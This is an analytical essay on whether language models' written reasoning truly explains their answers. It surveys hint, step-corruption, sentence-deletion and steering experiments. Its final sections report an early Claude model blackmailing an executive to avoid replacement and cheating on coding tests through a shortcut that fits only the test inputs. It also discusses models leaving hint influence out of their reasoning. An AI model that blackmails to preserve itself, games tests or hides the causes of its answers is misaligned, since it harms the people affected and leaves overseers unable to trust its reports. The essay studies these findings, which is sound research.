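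In one task from *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), a model marks a student's chemistry answer by filling in a checklist and then giving a score. The researchers first check whether the score agrees with the checklist. They then flip some entries, ask for the score again and see whether it changes to match. A model could pass the first test by guessing a score and filling in the checklist to fit, just as the woman's answer could fit her climb without explaining it. Passing both tests is much better evidence that the score depends on the checklist. Somov and colleagues conclude from their results that structures like this checklist work as "influential context rather than stable causal mediators".

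Failing the second test is harder to interpret. The model may have relied on the checklist but added up the points wrongly, which is why Somov and colleagues also let models hand the calculation to a separate tool. The student's work is also still in the prompt. A human marker who finds a tick beside a step the student plainly left out might sensibly go by the student's work and ignore the tick. That would not show that she had ignored the checklist when she first filled it in.

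### A hint that works mostly through the reasoning

In this invented example, researchers run the railing question many times, with and without the hint about the professor. They also swap the reasoning between runs, so that the model answers a prompt containing the hint from reasoning written without it, or the reverse. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model answers "aluminium".

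| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| No hint in the prompt | 20 | 60 |
| Hint in the prompt | 35 | 80 |

The hint raises the rate from 20 to 80 per cent, a gain of 60 points. When the hint is in the prompt but the reasoning comes from a run without it, the rate is 35 per cent. The hint cannot have influenced that reasoning, so 15 of the 60 points arise without any change in the reasoning, and the other 45 depend on the hint changing the reasoning.

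The reasoning is unfaithful by Wang and colleagues' formula, because the same text leads to different answers depending on whether the hint is in the prompt. It does well on a graded measure, since three quarters of the hint's effect passes through it. The fraction depends on the order of the calculation, as it did for the woman's habit and her wish for exercise. If we start with no hint and change only the reasoning, the rate rises by 40 points, and adding the hint to the prompt raises it by another 20, so the share is two thirds. The reasoning made a large difference on either calculation.

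These figures don't show whether the reasoning mentions the professor. One text might say "An expert recommends aluminium, so it is probably right", while another might discuss only salt air and rust. Either could account for the 45 points. The second text would resemble the manager's explanation in the case where her anger made her dwell on the price. "Because aluminium resists corrosion" may be a true explanation of the answer, even though the hint explains why the model wrote about corrosion rather than strength.

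A hint can also affect the answer through the text of the reasoning when the arguments in that text have no influence. Suppose the reasoning ends with "so the answer is aluminium", and the model repeats that line as its answer. All 45 points of the hint's effect would pass through the text, even if the sentences about corrosion made no difference. As with Davidson's climber, the cause would not be working as a reason. To rule this out, researchers would have to remove the last line and change the claims about corrosion, then see whether the answer changed.

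A full mediation result would not guarantee disclosure either. If the rate were 20 per cent in the bottom-left cell and 80 per cent in the top-right, the prompt would add nothing to what the reasoning already determined. The reasoning would then be complete in Jia and colleagues' sense, but it might still not mention the professor, in which case someone who wants to know what influenced the model would be unlikely to consider it complete.

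### Extending the answer from people to models

A learned heuristic is a shortcut acquired in training that links features of the input to an output, such as a tendency to choose whatever an expert recommends. If habits do not prevent a person's reasons from explaining her actions, perhaps learned heuristics do not prevent a model's stated reasoning from explaining its answers. Spelled out, the argument is:

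1. A reason can explain a person's action even if habits or emotions contributed to it.
2. A model's stated reasoning is related to its answer as a person's reasons are to her action.
3. Learned heuristics are to a model as habits are to a person.
4. Therefore, a model's stated reasoning can explain its answer even if learned heuristics contributed to it.

The earlier discussion of habits and emotions supports premise 1, but a reason still has to help cause the action. If the model had answered "aluminium" in 80 per cent of runs regardless of the reasoning it was given, its remarks about corrosion would not explain why the hint worked.

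Premise 2 is the weakest. What a model writes seems closer to what a person *says* her reasons are than to the reasons themselves, and people can give one reason but be moved by something else. A defender can reply that the woman gives her reason after she has climbed, whereas the model writes its reasoning first and then uses the text as input, like someone doing a long calculation on a scratchpad. Millière and Buckner think this comparison can mislead. When a person writes out a proof, each written step is a key part of the input to the next, but this need not be true of a model, and models can perform well even after training on nonsensical reasoning.

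The comparison is most plausible for long problems. Millière and Buckner note that writing out steps lets models solve problems with many dependent stages that they could not solve in a single pass through the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, discuss the view that the text is part of the computation in such cases. But they add that strings of meaningless dots sometimes help too, apparently by giving the network more steps in which to compute. So even if a model does better when it writes first, what it wrote may not explain the improvement. Premise 2 is therefore true of some answers and false of others, and only tests on each kind of question can show which.

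A more basic objection is that the instrumentalist account builds reasons out of beliefs and desires, and a piece of text is neither. A printed encyclopedia can contain the sentence "aluminium resists corrosion" without believing anything. The natural reply is that the model's reason consists of a state that works like a belief, which the text expresses or helps to sustain, and something that works like an end, which the prompt or the model's training supplies. Premise 2 then depends on whether models have such states.

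### Whether models act for reasons

Philosophers disagree about whether AI models have beliefs, and Millière and Buckner set out several positions. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein accept that models have internal states that represent things, but consider it debatable whether these states are beliefs, partly because a model's answers can change with the wording of the question. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are more confident, arguing that we reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, that models answer questions in the same sense, and that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions. However, people also say that a satnav "thinks" they are on another road, so ordinary ways of talking cannot settle the question alone.

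Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein propose a stricter test. An internal state counts as belief-like only if it tends to be accurate, fits logically with the model's other such states, can be read in the same way across different subjects, and guides what the model writes. The last requirement matters most here because a model could contain an accurate record of how aluminium behaves in salt air and not use it when choosing a metal, just as the woman could know that climbing is good for her and climb only out of fear.

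A separate difficulty is whether an AI system's goals count as desires. Patrick Butlin argues that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs for their value in reaching a goal over several steps. Some systems built on language models arguably meet this standard. But he thinks that to have desires, a system must also use goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Designers specify the goals of most such systems, so Butlin doubts that these systems have desires in this sense. It is unclear whether the instrumentalist account's broad reading of "wants" covers a goal that a designer has written into a prompt.

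In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) defends models on functionalist grounds. Functionalism holds that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, not its material. She argues that current reasoning models have states that play the right roles and that the models respond to reasons, at least weakly. If functionalism is true, a model's running on silicon is no objection. But one can accept functionalism and still doubt that the roles match, and Sekatskaya grants that researchers have more to discover about how similar the models' processing is to human thought.

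Philosophers have a similar dispute about reasoning. Paul Boghossian holds that someone who reasons to a conclusion must take her premises to support it. If that requires beliefs and models have none, then on his view models cannot reason. His condition resembles Korsgaard's requirement that an agent recognise a consideration as a reason, and it seems too demanding in similar cases, such as when someone puts the kettle on while thinking about a meeting. Cameron Buckner has elsewhere proposed a much weaker condition, which flexible judgements of similarity can meet if they are guided by useful rules of thumb. To meet it, a model would have to use general procedures that are sensitive to the structure of the problem, and memorised pairs of questions and answers would not be enough. The railing model might qualify if it would also choose sensibly among metals for a boat or a greenhouse, based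 on the properties that matter for each.

If the sceptics are right that models have no beliefs or desires, the conclusion of the analogy needs rewording, because nothing a model does would have a reason explanation in the sense that applies to the woman on the stairs. A model's stated reasoning could still explain its answer, just as an intermediate result explains a calculator's final figure, even if the answer also had other causes. People who want to know whether the remarks about corrosion produced the answer may not mind whether we call those remarks the model's reasons.

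### Heuristics that carry out the reasoning

Premise 3 has some support. Training strengthens a heuristic over many examples, and certain features of a prompt then trigger it, much as the lobby triggers the woman's habit. But a person can also do things that aren't habits, such as stopping to think, whereas training produces all of a language model's processing, including whatever allows it to write a sensible paragraph about rust. So a clause that excluded every learned contribution would also exclude the stated reasoning.

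Some heuristics may therefore be implementing causes, like the nerve signals that carry the woman's decision to her legs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a criterion for this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A network implements a simpler, higher-level computation if we can match parts of the network to the computation's variables so that changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable. The network and the computation must give the same results under these changes as well as when nobody interferes.

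One of their examples is a circuit with four inputs. It checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, then reports whether the two checks gave the same result. They also describe a small neural network that only multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. No single unit in the network stands for "the first two are equal", but a particular pair of units has matching values exactly when the first two inputs are equal. If we set that pair to match, the output changes just as it would if we set the result of the circuit's first check to "equal". The arithmetic is how the network makes the comparison, so it would be odd to ask which of the two *really* produced the output.

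The same could be true of a model that reasons about metals, even if its network consists of many small shortcuts. If replacing "steel rusts in salt air" with "steel is safe in salt air" changes the network's later states and its answer as the argument requires, the shortcuts are carrying out the argument. But a shortcut that leads straight from the professor's opinion to "aluminium" corresponds to no step in a paragraph about rust, and its effect on the answer either competes with the paragraph's effect or adds to it.

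We can't assume that a favourable match exists. Geiger and colleagues warn that loose rules for matching parts to variables make too many things count as implementations. Millière and Buckner report that researchers typically find only an approximate match between a network and a simple procedure, and sometimes find a collection of heuristics that can't be described simply. Premise 3 is too general, because heuristics can implement the reasoning, contribute alongside it or bypass it. Habits can also do all three, so the analogy is still useful, but only as a set of questions to ask about each heuristic.

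### The dispute over explainability

For oversight, it may not be enough that the stated reasoning made some difference to the behaviour. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and its stated reasoning is that the applicant's income is too low. Her income did lower her chances, but so did her postcode, which the reasoning omits. The explanation can still be true, just as it can be true that a woman takes the stairs for the exercise when she also fears lifts. But an inspector checking whether the model discriminates by neighbourhood needs to know about the postcode, and a true but partial explanation may make him less likely to look for it.

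Barez and colleagues argue that a model's stated reasoning is not enough to explain its answers without further checks. For the reasoning to be faithful, they require that the answer depend on its steps and that it disclose every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal computation. They also ask that the reasoning be sound, but less strictly, because a faithful account of a bad inference will contain that bad inference. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought, and estimate that about 22 per cent base a method or a safety argument on the assumption that such reasoning is faithful.

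Much of the evidence against that assumption comes from planted hints. If a hint changes the answer and the reasoning does not mention it, many researchers count the reasoning as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network computes many things at once, and a readable text has to leave most of them out. They argue that a hint can affect the answer through the reasoning without appearing in it, as in the railing example. They also report that many texts that fail the hint test pass other tests. One of these replaces the whole text with three dots and checks whether the answer changes.

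They are right that omitting a cause does not make an explanation false, but one of their arguments is less convincing. They reason that if a text leaves out the hint only because it is a short summary, further attempts at the same question should eventually produce a text that mentions it. When the hint came from a professor and they allowed 16 attempts, one of their three models produced at least one such text in about 90 per cent of cases. But if each text had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 per cent. A user normally sees one text, and the fact that the model might have written another that mentions the hint does not show that hers omits it only for brevity.

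Zaman and Srivastava reply that the measure does not rise automatically with extra attempts, because these hardly helped when they put the hint in the formatting instead. But as they suggest themselves, this may only be because models mention professors more readily than formatting.

Neither result of the test with dots is conclusive. If the answer changes, the dots may have disrupted the model because it rarely receives such input. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning may still have contributed. Barez and colleagues describe a model that can find the square root of 144 by recalling it, by calculating it or by recognising a similar problem, so removing one written step does not change the answer. They treat that step as irrelevant. But a written step, like the woman's decision to climb, may be a cause even when another route would have led to the same result.

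The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all stated reasoning is faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that it can be informative and recommend that people keep using it to monitor models. They still disagree about a hint that changes the answer and goes unmentioned. Barez and colleagues consider such a hint a critical cause that the text should disclose. The bank's inspector can reasonably demand this disclosure because he needs to know about the hint, but its omission does not show that the causes the text does mention had no effect.

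Barez and colleagues also consider whether their standard is unfair, since people rationalize too and nobody expects them to report every cause of what they do. They reply that in critical matters we can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas people often rely on a model's reasoning without such checks. They add that training can lead a model to hide its aims, while people do not normally learn to separate what they say from what they think. The ministers who cited obesity while protecting their shares had learned to do this, but training could produce the same separation in every copy of a model without anyone intending it. Researchers are also allowed to inspect a model's internal states, but nobody is entitled to inspect the manager's.

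These are good reasons to check a model's reasoning more thoroughly than we check a colleague's, but they do not support a different view of what makes an explanation true. If the content of the remarks about corrosion helped to produce the answer "aluminium", the remarks help to explain that answer, even if the inspector is right to complain that nobody told him about the professor.

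## Experiments on learned shortcuts and emotion-like states in language models

To test whether a model's stated reasoning helped produce its answer, researchers usually either add something to the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it, or edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Some now also alter the model's internal states while it is writing, including states that resemble emotions.

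### Early experiments, 2023 to 2025

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two early studies. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts that pushed models towards a particular answer, for instance by crediting that answer to an expert. The prompts influenced the models' answers, but the models did not mention this influence in their reasoning. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models by cutting it short, paraphrasing it or adding mistakes. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

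In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in prompts and looked only at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, which makes it harder to argue that hints are left out only because the reasoning is a short summary.

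Researchers at Anthropic found a different kind of mismatch in 2025, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the one and add the tens.

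The model seems to have done what Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. It gave the explanation that anyone would give for a sum, and it would have given the same one whatever had happened inside it. However, it wrote the explanation after its answer, just as the woman on the stairs explains her action afterwards, when her colleague questions her. The case therefore doesn't show that reasoning a model writes *before* its answer is equally inaccurate.

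### How often the reasoning mentions a hint

Young repeated the hint experiment with 12 models that anyone can download. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

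The rate also depended on the hint. When the prompt claimed that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, the reasoning acknowledged this in 35.5 per cent of the influenced cases. The rate was 53.9 per cent for a Stanford professor's opinion and 79.4 per cent for an answer key obtained without permission.

The figure for the professor depends heavily on the counting method. Young also measured the rate mainly by searching the reasoning for telltale phrases, which gave 97.3 per cent. The judge applied a stricter test by assessing whether the reasoning *relied* on the hint. Many texts therefore seem to mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. Similarly, a manager might admit that she is furious with Colin but insist that she is refusing his software because of the cost. A listener can learn from her admission that anger might have influenced her,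 but not whether the cost did.

One of the six hints consisted only of listing the wrong option first. Stafford's objection to the stockings experiment applies here, since the model sees the options in one order and cannot compare it with another. Young left this hint out of the comparison between types.

If a model changes its answer when a hint appears, the hint was very probably a contributing cause. But the hint may have worked mostly by changing what the model wrote, as in the invented railing example, so the experiment does not show that the hint was a bypassing cause. To find out, Young would have had to swap the reasoning between runs, as in that example.

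These rates are hard to generalize from one experiment to another. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8 per cent, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge applied a broader standard and that the model may have changed between the experiments.

Many models write out long reasoning and then a shorter answer for the user. Using a keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning passages but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers usually leave out the reasoning. In either case, a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

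### Corrupting one step of the reasoning

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They took problems that the model had solved correctly in several written steps, made one step false, deleted everything after it and let the model continue from there. If the model then reached a wrong answer, the false step was probably the cause. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached a wrong answer.

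| Model | School maths | Exam questions | Hard reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Without intervention, Gemma answered 86.5 per cent of the school maths problems correctly, its highest score, and 57.9 per cent of the puzzles, its lowest. Jia and Mu conclude that a model's reasoning constrains its answer more when the problem is hard for that model. The pattern also appeared within the exam questions, where a false step misled Gemma in 7.5 per cent of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7 per cent in global facts.

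The kind of error does not seem to explain the difference. Gemma went wrong 3.9 per cent of the time when Jia and Mu changed a number or an operation in a school maths problem, and 64.5 per cent of the time when they did the same in a difficult arithmetic problem with many stages.

Some of the figures are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and found that the false step had misled Gemma in 24 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 44 per cent by the automatic method. They found rates of 15 per cent for exam questions and zero for school maths, so the three tasks ranked in the same order under both methods. The DeepSeek model fits the pattern less well, perhaps because its training in reasoning taught it to check its steps. All three models are small, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

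When a false step misleads the model, the written reasoning is clearly a contributing cause of the answer. When the model recovers, the result is harder to interpret, because Gemma writes new steps after the false one, and those steps may well produce the answer. Similarly, someone who finds "2 + 3 = 7" in her notes and continues with 5 has hardly shown that she could have done the calculation without notes. Jia and Mu nevertheless infer from such recoveries that the written reasoning did not determine the answer, and they call it "silent bypass" if the model continues without mentioning the error.

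The label is also unreliable. Jia and Mu used a language model to judge whether Gemma had ignored or corrected each error. The judge classified between 4 and 89 per cent of Gemma's recoveries as cases of ignoring the error, depending on how they worded the instructions.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used a simpler test on 16 models. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it changed in 74 to 88 per cent of cases on five of the six kinds of task. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it changed in 0.1 per cent of cases when the task was to say whether a film review was positive or negative. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like GPT-5.4's on this task decorative.

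One of their examples suggests another interpretation. Given a review that called a film "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote several sentences about why this was a criticism. Deleting any one sentence made no difference to the answer, but each sentence on its own was enough to produce the answer "negative". The sentences may therefore have overdetermined the answer, and deleting them one at a time cannot distinguish sentences that have no effect from sentences that are each sufficient.

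The model Kimi-K2.5 solved 96 per cent of the school maths problems when it could write out its reasoning and 2 per cent when it had to answer immediately. Yet deleting a single sentence of that reasoning changed its answer only about 1 per cent of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this pattern scaffolding. They conclude that the particular steps are arbitrary, so people can trust the answers but not the explanations.

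That conclusion doesn't follow, because written calculations restate earlier results. Suppose the reasoning contains the sentences "Three boxes of four make 12 eggs. Taking 5 from 12 leaves 7." If we delete the first sentence, the second still contains the number 12, and the model can finish the sum. The model may have needed the first sentence to write the second, even though it no longer needs the first once both are written. Kimi's explanations could therefore be true even though most of their sentences fail the deletion test.

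The test is more informative when the answer is not obvious from the prompt. Basu and Chakraborty wrote reviews with conflicting signals, such as praise for the story and contempt for the acting. In three models, deleting a sentence changed 28 to 35 per cent of the answers to these reviews, compared with 3 to 18 per cent when the review pointed only one way. This agrees with what Jia and Mu found about difficulty. A learned heuristic that bypasses the reasoning may be enough to label an obvious review "negative", while the answer to a mixed review may depend more on the reasoning.

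### The control with neutral filler

Cutting text out of a model's reasoning, like replacing the reasoning with dots, can change an answer just by disrupting the model. Mendi and Bent (2026) designed a control for this in *Why2Speak*. They asked the model Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. With its reasoning switched off, the model spoke at 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2 per cent with its reasoning switched on.

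Mendi and Bent then kept only the first half of the reasoning, and 27.7 per cent of the decisions changed. When they replaced the reasoning with neutral text of the same length, 40.3 per cent changed. Losing its normal reasoning pushes the model towards speaking, whatever the reasoning said. The 27.7 per cent partly reflects that push, so it is not a reliable measure of how many decisions depended on what the second half said.

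The gap between the two figures better measures the influence of content. Keeping half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the original decisions than filler did. Mendi and Bent conclude that the reasoning is "neither fully causal nor simply decorative".

On average, then, the content of the reasoning contributes to the model's decisions. But it might have slightly influenced most of them, or it might have settled some and had no influence on the rest. Readers therefore can't tell from the average whether the reason the model wrote had anything to do with why it spoke at a particular moment.

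Mendi and Bent also looked for the point at which the model reaches its decision. They trained a simple classifier to predict the decision from the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes each token. Given one case in which the model would speak and one in which it would stay silent, the classifier could tell which was which about 66 per cent of the time before the reasoning began. Guessing would be right half the time, and a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation did almost as well as the one that used activations. The activation classifier did not improve until at least three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but by the end it was right about 98 per cent of the time.

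The reasoning would have looked much more like an after-the-fact rationalization if the decision had been readable from the start. The late rise is some evidence against rationalization, although the early signal was a little stronger in longer, more natural conversations. By the time the classifier reached 98 per cent, the model may already have written down its conclusion, and the classifier could be detecting that, which makes the figure less impressive.

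Finally, Mendi and Bent tried to train the model to rely more on its reasoning by giving it a bonus when cutting the reasoning short changed a correct decision. This didn't work, as the gap between real reasoning and filler in three training runs was between 6.3 and 11 points, no larger than before. They suggest that the model could earn the bonus by depending on the presence of some reasoning, regardless of its content.

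### Agents that walk into walls

A person can know a fact and not act on it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model. The model had to move around a small grid, collect a key and go through a locked door to reach a goal. In three cases, it chose a direction blocked by a wall, although it answered correctly when the researchers asked whether that direction was blocked.

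These cases illustrate why Herrmann and Levinstein require that a belief guide what a model writes. They do not show how common the problem is, because Okcu and colleagues picked them from a small set of failures. The researchers also asked their questions separately from the original decision, so the model may have worked out that there was a wall only because somebody asked.

In a larger experiment, Okcu and colleagues tracked the model's preferred move by interrupting its reasoning at many points and making it choose immediately. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the reasoning stated a clear conclusion, the preference had nearly always settled already, usually several hundred tokens earlier.

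The second half of such reasoning may be a rationalization, because a sentence cannot have caused a preference that the model already had when it wrote the sentence. But sentences written before the preference formed could have caused it, and later ones may help to keep it steady. Even when the model strongly favoured its eventual move, there was about a 9 per cent chance that its preference would still change before the end of the reasoning.

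Okcu and colleagues showed directly that the model's written reasoning could have a large effect on its move. They took the prompt from one decision and added part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. On average, the model gave the move that matched the added reasoning a probability of 60 to 67 per cent, and its original move only 13 to 17 per cent. The prompt therefore did not determine the move independently of the reasoning. If anything, the reasoning had too much influence, because it came from another position on the grid.

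In another test, the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. When the model was less than 70 per cent sure of its eventual move, it always switched to the suggested one. Even when it was at least 95 per cent sure, it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

This is strong evidence that the text is a cause, but much weaker evidence that the *reasons* in it are, because the added sentence gave no reason for the move. A model that follows a bare assertion so readily might just be repeating the last line of its own reasoning, like the railing model.

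### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The hints and edits in these experiments change what a model reads. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, published in April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic changed a model's internal states instead. They started with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm", "afraid" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, starting at the fiftieth token of each story, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

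The average activation for stories about desperation reflects many things besides desperation, such as the fact that the text is a story in English. To isolate the emotion, the researchers subtracted the average across all the emotions:

"desperate" vector = average activation in stories about desperation − average activation across all 171 emotions

They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. The result, an emotion vector, is a direction in which the activations tend to shift when a passage involves that emotion.

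The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says how much of the painkiller Tylenol he has taken and asks for advice. When the researchers raised the dose to a dangerous level and changed nothing else in the message, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model replied, and the "calm" vector became less active.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions because they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people. They stress that this does not show that the model feels anything, and that the mechanism may be very different from the human one. The angry manager's emotion outlasts the quarrel, but an emotion vector mostly reflects the emotion relevant to the text at that moment. When Claude writes a story, for example, the vectors follow the character's emotions. The researchers found no lasting emotional state of Claude's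 own, though the model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation.

### Steering and blackmail

Steering means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs:

new activation = old activation + strength × vector

The prompt stays the same, so if the model behaves differently, the added vector is the cause. Sofroniew and colleagues first tried this on preferences. They had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and scored each activity based on how often it won. Then they steered the model while it read some of the options. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the score of those options by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. If the scores follow the usual Elo scale from chess, an option previously tied with its rival would win about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

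This resembles the case where the manager's anger takes points off anything Colin proposes. The steering changed how attractive an option was, but the options' other features still made a difference. An activity that Claude had strongly disliked, such as helping to defraud elderly people, would have needed far more than 212 points to overtake one it liked.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes an experiment in which the model plays an email assistant at an invented company. It reads that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed someone in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does. Steering with "desperate" raised the blackmail rate, and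 steering with "calm" lowered it.

Negative emotions differed in their effects. Moderate steering with "anger" made blackmail more common, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so could no longer use it for blackmail. Reducing "nervous" also made blackmail more common, as if nervousness had been holding the model back. These differences make it unlikely that just any disturbance to the activations would have led to blackmail. That possibility needs checking because when Okcu and colleagues tried to steer gpt-oss-20b towards a particular move, they succeeded in 3.6 per cent of cases, exactly as often as with a random vector.

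The "desperate" vector may be part of how the reasons in the model's text led to blackmail, rather than a competing explanation. It became most active when the model wrote about how urgent its situation was, with only seven minutes left, and decided on blackmail. If the model's remark about the deadline activated the vector, and the vector then made blackmail more likely, the vector was an implementing cause. In that case, the deadline had its effect through the desperation, and "It blackmailed him because it was running out of time" is true.

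### Cheating with composed reasoning

In the other main experiment, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. One task was to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. After its correct solution proved too slow, Claude noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and used a shortcut that worked only for lists with that property. The "desperate" vector grew more active with each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating and subsided once the tests passed.

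Steering with "desperate" made this sort of cheating more common, and steering with "calm" made it less common. When the researchers reduced "calm", the text often showed emotion, with outbursts in capital letters and open talk of cheating. Increasing "desperate" raised cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as "composed and methodical" and gave no hint of what was causing the cheating.

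This is the closest parallel in these experiments to the manager who calmly tells Colin that his software costs too much. As in her case, leaving out the emotion does not make the stated reason false. If the model writes that the shortcut will pass the tests because of a property the tests share, it may well use the shortcut for exactly that reason. The "desperate" vector could explain why passing the tests counted for more than writing code that works in general, just as anger could make the manager give the price more weight. The stated reasoning would then be incomplete, and the omission would be serious for someone who has to decide whether to trust the code.

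Alternatively, the vector may have made the model cheat whatever it wrote, bypassing the reasoning. The rise in cheating does not distinguish these possibilities, but researchers could do so by telling the steered model that they will also test its code on lists without the special property. If the model then gave up the shortcut, its belief that the shortcut would pass was still influencing its choice despite the steering. If it used the shortcut anyway, its composed explanation would look much more like an excuse.

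### What a state can do and what it did

Steering can show how a state affects behaviour when researchers add it, but not how much the state affects behaviour without their intervention. A drug that makes people panic might lead most of them to take the stairs to avoid a lift, but we could not infer that panic is why people in the building usually take the stairs.

The blackmail experiment likewise doesn't show how much desperation contributed to the original 22 per cent rate. Even if adding "desperate" raised the rate to 60 per cent (an invented figure), removing whatever desperation the model already had might lower it from 22 to 5 per cent, or only to 20. In the first case, desperation would have been behind most of the original blackmail. In the second, most of it would have had other causes.

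The effect of "calm" doesn't show that desperation caused the blackmail, because adding calm is not the same as removing desperation. Calm might discourage blackmail whatever was causing it, just as a sedative would keep many people from climbing stairs whatever their reason for climbing.

The vector's activity in ordinary runs is better evidence about what happened without steering, but the vector might become active because the model is considering blackmail, rather than the other way round, since desperate characters in stories do such things. The coding task is more persuasive because the vector began to rise after the first failures, before the model had thought of cheating, as we would expect if desperation helped to cause the cheating.
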